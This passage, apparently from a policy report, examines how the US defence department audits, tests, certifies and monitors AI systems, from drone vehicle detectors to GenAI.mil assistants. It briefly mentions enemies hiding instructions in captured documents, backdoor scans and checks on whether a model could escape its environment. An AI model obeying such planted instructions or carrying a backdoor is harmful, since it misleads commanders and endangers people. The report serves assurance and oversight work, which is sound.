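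Auditors depend on testers in a similar way. DoD OIG (2025) audited the MQ-4C Triton, a large naval surveillance drone, and found that the programme office had not corrected faults found in developmental testing, including some that kept the Navy from starting initial operational testing. The Navy had nevertheless declared the aircraft ready for initial use, according to Defense Daily's *MQ-4C Approved For Initial Use Despite Deficiencies That Could Prevent Mission Success*. By March 2025 the Navy had received 20 of the 27 aircraft it planned to buy. The auditors could publish these findings but had no authority to ground the aircraft.

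The reviews may soon share more evidence. DOT&E plans to draw on contractors' tests, developmental tests and security-authorisation data for its operational assessments. This would reduce repeated work, but a mistake in a contractor's data could then affect several reviews that look independent.

### When the audit and the test disagree

Suppose three companies compete for the detector contract. The winner must deliver software by 1 June that finds at least 90% of 500 armoured vehicles recorded on video. The winning company delivers in May, and its software finds 465 of the vehicles, or 93%. The contracting officer signs the acceptance form and pays the agreed $4 million. An auditor who reads the whole file sees a fair competition, an early delivery and a correct payment.

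In the operational test, the radio link compresses the video and a third of the vehicles stand under trees. Crews with the detector give timely warnings in 49 of 80 runs, and crews without it do so in 48, so the detector barely helps them. The auditor made no mistake, because the contract mentioned neither the radio link nor the crews and the company delivered everything it had promised. An auditor with a wider remit might ask whether the contract reflected what the users needed, but would still need the test results to answer.

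Suppose a unit buys a different detector in a hurry. An officer picks a familiar company without a competition and never writes down why. The company bills for 5,000 hours of video labelling at $50 an hour but has timesheets for only 3,200, so $90,000 of the bill is unsupported. The purchase fails its audit even though the detector works well in the exercise, where crews using it give timely warnings in 68 of 80 runs.

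Some of these failings are unrelated to performance, but poor records can weaken the technical evidence. If nobody recorded which software version flew in the 80 runs, testers can't tell whether the result applies to the version now in service.

Auditors can also expose problems that no range trial would, such as cost. For an AI targeting aid on the XM-30 infantry combat vehicle, the US Army received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that Army officials told auditors they had rejected the offer.

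### GAO's reviews of AI purchases

That GAO review, published in April 2026, covered 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, along with 44 related contracts and agreements. Four of the acquisitions were in defence: Maven, the XM-30 aid, an Air Force chatbot, and Project Linchpin, through which the US Army is building shared AI infrastructure and buying test services. GAO used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities at DoD to help select the defence cases. It chose all the cases for variety, so its findings can't show how common a problem is across the department.

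GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, because none of their policies required it. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to assess disaster damage from aerial pictures. Officials noticed that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record, so other officials using the same contract might not have learned of the problem.

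Officials told GAO that DoD first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities quickly, and that its early contracts lacked the terms needed to hold vendors accountable. Officials have since been adding model performance requirements. The inspector general's earlier report could still be right that officials monitored the contracts properly, but compliance with a contract that sets few requirements is weak evidence of quality.

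GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to collect and share such lessons, and all four agreed. GAO still listed the four recommendations as open in July 2026, which is not unusual after three months.

GAO's older recommendations to DoD have been open for much longer. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that DoD had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no concrete plan or timetable for writing any. For comparison, GAO asked 13 companies how they buy AI. According to the law firm Crowell, GAO sorted 31 factors from their answers into five categories, including testing and evaluating proposed solutions. GAO recommended department-wide guidance first, followed by tailored guidance from the Army, Navy and Air Force.

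In August 2026, GAO listed the first recommendation as open and partially addressed, and the other three as open. Its notes on their status date from between late 2023 and May 2025, so DoD may have done more since. The notes show that the delay was partly because the services were waiting for DoD to act first.

### Tiers of certification and an inventory of parts

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) proposes ways to fill these gaps. Courtney is a US Navy engineering officer, and the paper appeared at the Naval Postgraduate School's annual acquisition symposium. It estimates that an ATO usually takes three to six months or longer, which is too slow for DoD's 30-day target for adopting new frontier models. This estimate is uncertain, because Carroll searched for reliable figures on approval times and found none. Adoption is delayed further because a test authority in one service does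 not have to accept, or even read, another service's evidence.

Courtney would have a joint board certify models in three tiers:

- Low-risk office software, such as chatbots and document summarisers, would go through automated security scans and performance benchmarks within 72 hours.
- Mission-support software, such as aids to intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review when a second service wanted a model that another had already certified.
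- Safety-critical software, including targeting and autonomous weapons, would need a full assurance case.

The detector would probably fall in the middle tier on its unarmed drone and in the top tier if it cued a weapon. Matching effort to risk is sensible, but the outcome depends heavily on who assigns the tier. An assistant that summarises captured documents could be classed as either a document summariser or an aid to intelligence analysis, and an enemy can hide instructions in those documents. The 15-day limit might be long enough to confirm that the detector runs on another service's ground stations, but not to fly it over enough vehicles in unfamiliar terrain.

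Courtney also wants to make adversarial testing a mandatory part of testing the model itself. DoD's manual already requires attacks on the AI during live-fire testing, so the change would mainly expose weaknesses earlier and in systems that never reach a live-fire test.

Each model would then travel with an AI bill of materials, an inventory in seven parts:

1. a model card, with the design, origin, performance and known weaknesses
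2. a data card, with the sources, labelling and gaps of the training and test data
3. the history of how the developer trained the model
4. every pre-trained part that somebody else made, with its licence
5. the software libraries it needs
6. the results of adversarial tests
7. the government's rights to each part

The fourth item matters for an image detector because developers often start from a public model, and some public models have licences that rule out commercial or government use. If researchers found a backdoor in one of these models, officials could also search the inventories for systems built on it. But an inventory contains only what the supplier knows and chooses to declare. An auditor can confirm that all seven parts are present, but someone has to test the system to find out whether the declared weaknesses are the real ones.

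The paper gives no cost estimates and predicts resistance from military services that want to keep their own certification authority. Congress has ordered DoD to set up a team to develop performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. The team's framework is due by June 2027, which Courtney considers too late for projects already under way, such as Agent Network.

### How the contract decides what testers can do

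A test team can usually examine only what the buyer obtained the right to examine. If the contract for the detector lets the government use the software but not access its parameters, nobody in government can scan it for a backdoor. DoD's manual tells programme managers to provide training data and model specifications, but they can't provide material they never acquired. Courtney notes that commercial licences may limit software to particular programmes, users or environments. The paper proposes a standard clause giving all parts of DoD the right to use, modify, test and redeploy a model. The clause would help with new contracts, but existing ones would still need renegotiation. A supplier that refuses to release its parameters might still let government analysts run their scans on its premises.

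Rights to results and to further tests also matter. In GAO's review, FEMA could not share its damage model's outputs with other federal and state bodies because it had not secured certain data rights. On another project, the agency used an existing contract to save time, then found it could not require the vendor to run tests after the award.

Some commercial software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without the supplier's consent. Under such a clause, a unit that found the detector worked poorly in woodland might be unable to warn an ally about to buy it. The contract should at least let the government share full results with other services, allies and auditors, and publish a summary that would not help an enemy.

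Testers can keep up with updates only if the supplier gives them enough notice. Suppose a supplier releases a new version on the first of each month and gives five days' notice, but testers need 21 days to repeat the main tests. The unit will spend about 16 days of every month using a version that nobody has finished testing. A contract could prevent this by requiring 30 days' notice and letting the unit keep the old version until testers approve the new one. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the government also needs a version number it can check, or it may not notice a change.

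An acceptance threshold needs a sample size as well as a percentage. Suppose that, under the contract, a detector passes if it finds at least 180 of 200 armoured vehicles, or 90%. A detector with a true recall of 88% would still pass about 23% of the time, while one with a true recall of exactly 90% would fail about 44% of the time. If the government wants no more than a 5% chance of accepting a detector with a true recall of 90% or below, it has to require 188 out of 200. But then a detector with a true recall of 93% would fail about two times in three. A larger test would reduce the risk for both sides, so they should agree on its size and who pays for it before signing.

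The contract should also name the conditions, such as a minimum recall under trees, and specify whose data will be used to judge them. GAO cites White House budget office guidance that independent evaluators should use data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resembles what the system will encounter in use. Maven's managers reduced the risk in another way, by giving several vendors small contracts and testing what each produced before committing to larger purchases.

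### The Army's command-and-control prototype

In July 2025 the US Army chose a team led by Anduril to develop a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The $100 million purchase used an other transaction agreement, according to the US Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Such agreements are faster and generally exempt from federal acquisition regulations, but GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the award.

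On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer and the prototype's authorising official, signed an internal memo calling for the prototype to "be treated as very high risk". Breaking Defense first reported the memo, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) carries an account by Reuters, which saw it. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, commented on the memo without disputing its authenticity. Chiulli wrote that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and that no log recorded what users did. The platform also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still awaiting assessment.

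*Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that the memo also criticised an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". The public record does not show whether the agreement with Anduril required access controls or logs. Either way, the purchase did not ensure that the prototype had them, and a security review found the gap. An auditor checking dates and payments might have recorded a fast delivery and missed the gap.

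Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, a partner in the project, said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Both replies and the memo could be true, since the counts of code flaws concerned outside applications, and a system can show everything to everyone without a flaw in any one company's code. Garciga said that the review had helped the Army sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and mitigate them. It is reasonable to see the episode as the process working, because early prototypes often have serious faults and the Army looked for them. But the authorising official did find basic controls missing from a system meant to carry classified information.

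Congress considered making half of the programme's 2026 development funds conditional on further assurances from the department, according to The Washington Times (2025). By August 2026 the Army had changed how it admitted software. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that NGC2 then combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said each application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before admission. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it.

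These measures address the complaint in the memo about unassessed applications. The Axios account relies largely on Army officials and does not establish whether a user's clearance now limits what they can see, or how many of the original vulnerabilities remain. The same exercise, in the Mojave Desert, revealed problems that a code scan would have missed. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connections, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

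## Keeping the evidence valid after deployment

A platform such as NGC2 can differ from the tested version within weeks because any of its many vendors may release an update. Its surroundings also change, which can cause drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results less informative. DoD warns in its guidebook on developmental testing that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from any particular test. For agents, Richard and colleagues conclude that some evidence can be gathered only once they are in use, so officials have to keep reconsidering whether to field them.

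### What makes old results expire

A new model version is the clearest case, because retraining can alter how the detector responds to any image. Smaller changes can matter as much. If a crew lowers the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 to find more tanks, the recall and false-mark rate in the test report no longer apply, even though the model is the same. A language-model assistant's behavior also depends on its tools and system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. Adding "keep answers under 100 words" to the prompt could make the assistant leave a mined bridge out of its summary.

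Users make many such changes themselves. By July 2026, GenAI.mil, DoD's portal for commercial language models, supported more than 100,000 custom agents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). If each agent has its own instructions and files, testing the underlying model covers only part of what users rely on.

Stored memory can cause drift in ordinary assistants as well as in command agents. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the portal's version of Grok offers persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" that capture institutional knowledge. A playbook with the wrong fuel consumption for a lorry could make every later supply plan wrong until someone corrects the figure.

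The detector has no such memory, but a unit may take it from farmland to a desert, where the light, the civilian vehicles and the share of armoured vehicles are different. The enemy also adapts, and adapts faster if the detector works well. Crews whose tanks survive under a certain kind of netting will tell other crews, and recall will fall for the vehicles that matter most.

### Recording, monitoring and retesting

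The first step is to record exactly what was tested. For the detector, this means the model file, threshold, camera, video compression and the crews' training. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, lets a unit check that its copy of the model is identical to the tested one. For an assistant, the record should also include the system prompt, tools, document sources and stored memory.

A unit can't calculate a hash for a model that runs on the supplier's computers, so it depends on the supplier to declare changes. In NSPM-11, the White House told national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives testers a basis for demanding notice, but the memorandum doesn't define a material change, and a supplier might regard a new system prompt as minor.

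The programme should then decide in advance which changes require new tests.

| Trigger | Example | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer adds winter images to the detector's training data | The full set of recorded video, a backdoor scan and flights in the worst conditions |
| New prompt, tool or setting | An assistant gains access to a second database | The tasks that use it, and attacks through documents in it |
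| Accumulated memory | An assistant has kept the same project for three months | Standard tasks with the memory in place and again with it cleared |
| New theatre | The unit moves from farmland to desert | Flights there over vehicles with trackers, and a new estimate of how many marks will be right |
| Enemy adaptation | A patrol finds unfamiliar panels on a tank | Flights over copies of the panels |

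Political decisions can also force a change of model. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in early 2026 DoD ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems after a dispute over limits on their use. A judge ruled in August that the department had acted illegally, but any tool that switched to another company's model still needed new tests.

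Between retests, the unit should monitor both inputs and outcomes. Input data arrive immediately and in large amounts, and software can compare the brightness, colours and flight heights in today's video with those in the test data. It can also count how many boxes the detector draws per hour. If the detector drew 3 boxes an hour in tests and now draws 11, someone should look at the video. But a change in the inputs doesn't prove that performance has fallen, since a new camera may shift the colours harmlessly. Performance could also fall with hardly any change in the averages, for example if six tanks get a new paint scheme that defeats the detector.

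Crews should report incidents, including near misses such as a wrong mark that an operator caught. A useful report preserves the video, the software version and the operator's decision, so that testers can reproduce the fault. NSPM-11 defines AI incident response to include both accidental malfunctions and attacks, which is sensible because a crew often can't tell which has occurred.

Finally, the approving official should set conditions for restricting or withdrawing the system before anyone has a reason to defend it. For example, the unit might stop using the detector in woodland after two serious misses there, and withdraw it everywhere if its recall falls below 80% in a check flight. It helps if the approval expires unless someone renews it. Otherwise a unit can keep using a deteriorating system until someone proves it has deteriorated, which can take a long time.

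### How long it takes to notice a fall in recall

Suppose the detector's recall, or hit rate, was 90% in testing, and the unit wants to know if it drops to 85%. Each week the unit confirms five armoured vehicles and checks whether the detector had marked them. The unit accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if recall is still 90%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if it has fallen to 85%. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. The number of vehicles needed is approximately:

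n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.90 − 0.85)]²

The square roots measure how much individual results vary at each level of recall. The multipliers come from the normal distribution, with 1.645 corresponding to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 to the 80% power. The test is one-sided because only a fall in recall matters. The formula gives about 253 vehicles, so at five a week the test takes almost 51 weeks. The unit would raise the alarm if the detector missed 34 or more of the 253. By then, a detector whose recall had fallen to the lower level would have missed about 13 more vehicles than one still working at 90%.

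| Recall falls from 90% to | Confirmed vehicles needed | Weeks at 5 a week | Weeks at 25 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | about 253 | 51 | 10 |
| 80% | about 69 | 14 | 3 |
| 70% | about 20 | 4 | 1 |

Service data therefore reveal a collapse fairly quickly, but a gradual decline takes a very long time to detect. The real delay could be longer, because vehicles confirmed on the same day are not fully independent.

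A unit might try to notice a drop in recall sooner by checking more often. For example, it could raise an alarm whenever the detector misses 5 or more vehicles in a block of 20. If recall is still 90%, about 4% of blocks will trigger a false alarm. A unit with 260 confirmations a year checks 13 blocks, so its chance of at least one false alarm in the year is about 44%. The rule can still be useful if an alarm leads to a quick check, such as a flight over a few of the unit's own vehicles, instead of immediate withdrawal of the detector.

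The source of the confirmations matters more than their number. Suppose 200 armoured vehicles pass through an area and the detector marks 170 of them, or 85%. Crews follow up its marks and confirm 85 of those vehicles. Patrols happen to find 6 of the 30 that it missed. The unit's records then show that the detector marked 85 of 91 confirmed vehicles, a recall of 93%, so it appears to have improved. To avoid this error, the unit needs confirmations that don't depend on the detector, such as those from people searching all the video from randomly chosen flights.

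Rerunning a fixed set of recorded video each week is cheaper and will catch an accidental software change within days, but it can't reveal a change in the enemy's camouflage because the recordings stay the same.

### Freezing the model or updating it

Freezing the detector keeps its software identical to the tested version. This suits a stable mission, but it leaves known weaknesses in place and gives an enemy longer to study them. Updating the software can repair those weaknesses but makes some of the old evidence obsolete.

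Regression tests show what an update has broken. Testers run the old and new versions on the same cases and look at each case where the results differ. Suppose the old detector finds 460 of 500 vehicles and the new one finds 470, so recall rises from 92% to 94%. The new version finds 25 vehicles that the old one missed, but misses 15 that the old one found. Suppose also that 50 of the 500 vehicles were parked under trees, and that 12 of the newly missed vehicles and only 2 of the newly found ones were among them. If the old version found 41 of those 50, recall in woodland has fallen from 82% to 62%. Overall recall has improved, but the claim that the detector finds at least 80% of vehicles in every listed condition is no longer true. A unit in open country might still want the update, while one in woodland should keep the old version.

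In a staged release, the programme gives the new version to a few people before everyone else. First, the new detector runs unseen beside the old one during real flights. If the two disagree about 40 vehicles in 1,000, analysts can concentrate on those 40, but the comparison will not reveal vehicles that both versions miss. Next, one unit uses the new version while the others wait. All units keep the old version installed so that they can switch back.

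A staged release limits the harm from a fault more reliably than it reveals the fault. If a fault appears in 1 flight in 100, a trial of 30 flights has only a 26% chance of showing it, so monitoring is still necessary after the wider release.

### The 30-day aim

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War directed CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest frontier models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The department made this a "primary procurement criterion" and said it could not work with models that were "months or years old". The directive calls for the ability to deploy new models quickly, which is slightly softer than an order to adopt every one within a month. The strategy sets no minimum amount of testing for those 30 days. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law, which could include a retest required only by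 department policy.

NSPM-11 says only "without delay", although War on the Rocks attributes a one-month mandate to it as well. The memorandum ordered officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October 2026, including methods for sustaining high-security systems in service. Officials were to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see some of them.

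In practice, DoD has taken longer than 30 days. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil about eight weeks after it reached commercial customers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Work on a version of ChatGPT for the portal began in February, and DoD launched it, along with Grok, on 31 August. An unnamed source told DefenseScoop that ChatGPT launched with version 5.4 of its underlying model and that version 5.6 would follow soon. A first installation requires new computing arrangements, so later updates may be faster.

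### What DoD disclosed about GenAI.mil

When it announced ChatGPT Mil, the Department of War said it had accredited the product at Impact Level 5, a cloud-security standard that covers sensitive unclassified data. The announcement gives no model version, error rate or other test result. The accreditation is evidence about how well the system protects data, but an assistant that meets the standard could still invent a paragraph of a regulation.

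The testing described in the press also concerned security. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official called preparing a frontier model for the portal "arduous". While the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. DoD may have tested accuracy without announcing it, but a staff officer can't learn from these accounts how often ChatGPT omits an important fact from a logistics report. DoD's request for a standard test harness, Mystic Depot, suggests that its evaluators lacked some of the tools to measure this.

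The lack of published results matters more because so many people use the portal. It had attracted more than 1.7 million unique users by the August launch, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure for September. If 2 million people each made one request a week and 1 answer in 1,000 contained a harmful error, there would be 2,000 such errors a week. The Navy has also made GenAI.mil its mandatory generative-AI platform for sensitive unclassified work, according to *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026). However, officials don't intend the portal's models for combat, and people can check most office documents before anyone acts on them.

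Heavy use also makes drift much easier to catch here than in the detector. Experts would need to grade a random sample of about 390 answers to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, with the same power and false-alarm rate as before. DoD could grade that many every week, provided that privacy rules let the graders see the requests.

### The case for speed and the case for testing

Every month of delay leaves staff with a weaker model, possibly one with security flaws that the vendor has fixed elsewhere. The benefits of access can be large. DoD told Congress that nine writers at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce an exercise order in six weeks, work that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. That comparison doesn't measure the quality of the order, but planners who have to wait for a better model still miss out on a real benefit.

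In War on the Rocks, Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry argue that rushing deployment can be self-defeating, because operators stop trusting a model whose failures nobody has studied and then work around it. They note that DoD increased the number of vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff and facilities. They also cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but such a wide range is a good reason to test a model on the tasks it will perform.

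Which side is right depends largely on how likely a new model is to have a serious hidden fault. Suppose the present model makes errors in 6% of summaries. A new one normally makes errors in 3%, but in 30% if it has a serious fault. Suppose also that a month of testing catches 80% of such faults, and that staff keep the old model when testing finds one.

| Chance of a serious fault | Average error rate if deployed at once | Average error rate after a month of testing |
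|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 3.1% |

If the chance of a fault is 10%, testing is clearly worthwhile, because keeping the old model for another month does almost no harm and the later gain is large. If the chance is 1%, testing leaves staff with an error rate of 6% instead of 3.3% for a month, and the later gain of about 0.2 percentage points takes about 14 months to make up for it. By then the vendor will probably have replaced the model. Good monitoring strengthens the case for deploying quickly, since staff would find a serious fault in service sooner. The case for testing is much stronger where one error could kill someone, because an average error rate doesn't reflect how serious a single error can be.

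### What evaluators could do in 30 days

A month is enough for a useful evaluation of an assistant for office work if the benchmarks, graders and contract rights are ready before the model is released.

| Days | Work | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Record the configuration, then run security scans and known attacks | Whether old flaws have returned |
| 4–12 | Give the old and new models the same mission tasks | Which tasks have improved or become worse |
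| 8–20 | Have users try real work while experts attack the riskiest uses | Failures that the benchmark doesn't include |
| 21–25 | Change prompts or filters and rerun the affected tests | Whether the repairs work |
| 26–30 | Release the model to a small group and keep the old one available | Common faults in daily use |

Grading is likely to be the bottleneck. If the team runs 200 sets of patrol reports five times each, it has 1,000 summaries to grade. If two officers grade each summary separately and take ten minutes each, this takes about 333 hours, or roughly a week for eight officers. Grading the old model's summaries too doubles the work, unless the team has kept its earlier grades.

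Thirty days is too short to learn how three months of stored memory affect an agent, or how an enemy responds once it knows which model a headquarters uses. It is also too short to rule out rare faults when people have to check each result. Showing that an error occurs in fewer than 1 run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent error-free runs, and checking them at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours. DoD could therefore reasonably approve a new model after 30 days for drafting and summarising unclassified documents if people check its output. If DoD wanted to use the same model in an agent that ranks targets, the month's results would be a starting point for tests of the agent's tools, its memory and the officers who supervise it.

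## Who answers when systems are assured unevenly

An approval that covers drafting documents but not ranking targets works only if somebody enforces the limit and answers for breaches. DoD has rules for this, but its projects follow them unevenly. The best public evidence comes from two GAO reviews in 2026, one of responsible AI across the department and one of the operational test office.

### Ten projects under the same memo

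In a review published on 14 October, GAO surveyed ten DoD components about one AI project each, out of more than 300 in the department. The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance, according to KJZZ. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the six tenets in DoD's 2021 memo on responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

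DoD's central work on responsible AI was also behind schedule. By April 2026, DoD had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan, and by February CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, as Military Times reports. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, such as guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Four components said that during the gap they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased.

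Ten answers are too few to establish a rate for the department. GAO didn't choose the projects at random, and even if it had, the 95% interval for four in ten would run from about 12% to 74%. Some projects were at an early stage, so "don't know" may mean that nobody had decided yet. A project could also test thoroughly under requirements that don't mention the tenets. Most components had taken at least initial steps, according to ExecutiveGov, and a team that has identified risks may be better off than one that hasn't looked for them. The survey does show that practice varied among ten projects under the same memo. Nobody outside DoD can check how widely it varies across the department, partly because the department's inventory of AI work left out classified activities when GAO reviewed it earlier.

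DoD agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing gap. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. A worse sign is that CDAO officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being restructured.

### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office, DOT&E, to drop functions that he considered redundant or that no law required. He expected to save $300 million a year and get weapons to units faster. The office's civilian posts fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

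GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, examines the effects. The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 the year before. Some had ended or merged with others, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee some of the rest. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about 2.1 to 5.8. A GAO breakdown shows authorised posts recovering to 45 by January 2026, which would lower the ratio to about 3.8. However, the breakdown may omit some posts, as it lists only 89 before the cut.

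Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, or had some outside their expertise. They thought this made units more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They have an interest in saying so, but the workload figures support them. Stopping a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

The same staff feared that the military services could use a streamlined purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee programmes on this route. An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon bought this way would still be subject to the testing duties in Directive 3000.09, but the programme might lose the outside official who would notice a poor test. The armoured-vehicle detector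 on its unarmed drone would probably have neither the directive's testing duties nor that outside official.

### Waivers and who sees them

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) lets any of four senior officials ask the Deputy Secretary to waive senior review of a weapon in cases of urgent need. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a loophole. The waiver does remove senior officials' check of the test results, and the directive sets no limit on how long it can last, but the separate duty to test the weapon still applies.

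Exemptions may matter more than waivers. A DoD spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no programme had met the conditions for review or those that did had received waivers. The conditions exclude semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment. DoD is supposed to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, but the directive doesn't require it to publish those decisions.

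Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of each waiver and give the reason, the system and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, although it can have a classified annex, and DoD does not have to make it public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, DoD must also explain any change to the directive within 30 days and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

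These laws probably don't cover most decisions of the Barrier Removal Board, which, according to War on the Rocks, can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. For example, if the board excused a programme from part of DoD's manual on operational testing, Section 1061 would not apply, because the waiver would not be under Directive 3000.09. No public list of the board's decisions appears to exist, so outsiders can't tell whether it has waived tests or only paperwork. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy in War on the Rocks but consider the removal of many old barriers overdue.

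The June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 sets stricter terms for a different kind of waiver. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An exception can last at most a year, and the agency's head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Waivers for tests could also expire after a fixed period.

### Who owns assurance under NSPM-11

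Assurance is one of the memorandum's four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry object that this pillar names no office responsible for the work and directs no funding to it. The pillar does place the duty on "the national security enterprise", which covers DoD, the intelligence agencies and others. Later sections give the Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, and assign the standard test methods to the same three officials. But the memorandum makes nobody responsible for confirming that a particular system is fit for use.

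The memorandum's accountability pillar holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable "at every level of command", but only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. Even on these, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying lip service to rights. A commander whose unit relied on an untested detector would have to answer for it under other rules.

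### One failure and five people

Suppose a detector marks a lorry carrying timber as a target. A drone crew accepts the mark, a mortar team fires on the lorry, and four civilians die. The detector had received a new software version two weeks earlier. Investigators establish the following:

| Person | What the person knew | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The new version wrongly marked 9 of 150 timber lorries (6%), though only 1% of civilian vehicles overall | Delivered it with the 6% figure in an appendix |
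| Tester | All the government's results came from the old version | Said so, and asked for three weeks to repeat the main tests |
| Approving official | The tester's warning, but not the appendix | Approved the update without new tests and with no end date |
| Commander | The detector had approval for warnings to ground troops | Had its accepted marks sent straight to the mortar team |
| Operator | Only what the screen showed, with 12 seconds for each mark | Accepted the mark |

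Crews in another unit had already caught the same mistake twice, but had no way to report it outside their unit.

The developer met the contract, which limited only the overall rate, and disclosed the weakness where few people would read it. Good records at least let investigators find the change. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, DoD's September 2026 software instruction requires teams that use AI to write or test code to record the models, versions and main datasets, and it holds developers fully accountable for the code. A similar record for the detector would let investigators trace the 6% figure to the images added in the last round of training.

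The tester gave an accurate warning, but would have been at fault for presenting old results as if they applied to the new version. The approving official knew the evidence was missing. Accepting the update could still have been reasonable if the old version had a dangerous fault. It is harder to defend an approval with no end date and no condition on how the unit could use the software.

Once the commander sent the detector's marks to the mortar team, a false detection could kill people instead of just making a company halt. This arguably made the detector part of a semi-autonomous weapon that nobody had tested. The commander could reply that the drone was unarmed and that people decided when to fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would rule out this defense because it treats the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

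The operator made the last visible decision, with the least time and information. If the video clearly showed logs, the operator should have rejected the mark, but if compression had blurred the load into something like a gun barrel, another trained operator would probably have accepted the mark too. An inquiry that began with the operator's decision might never get to the missing tests.

This risk grows as people move further from individual decisions. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That statement does more to establish who is to blame than whether that person had the time and evidence to decide well.

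### What the law reaches

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, applies a version of this rule to British commanders, but the United States hasn't joined it.

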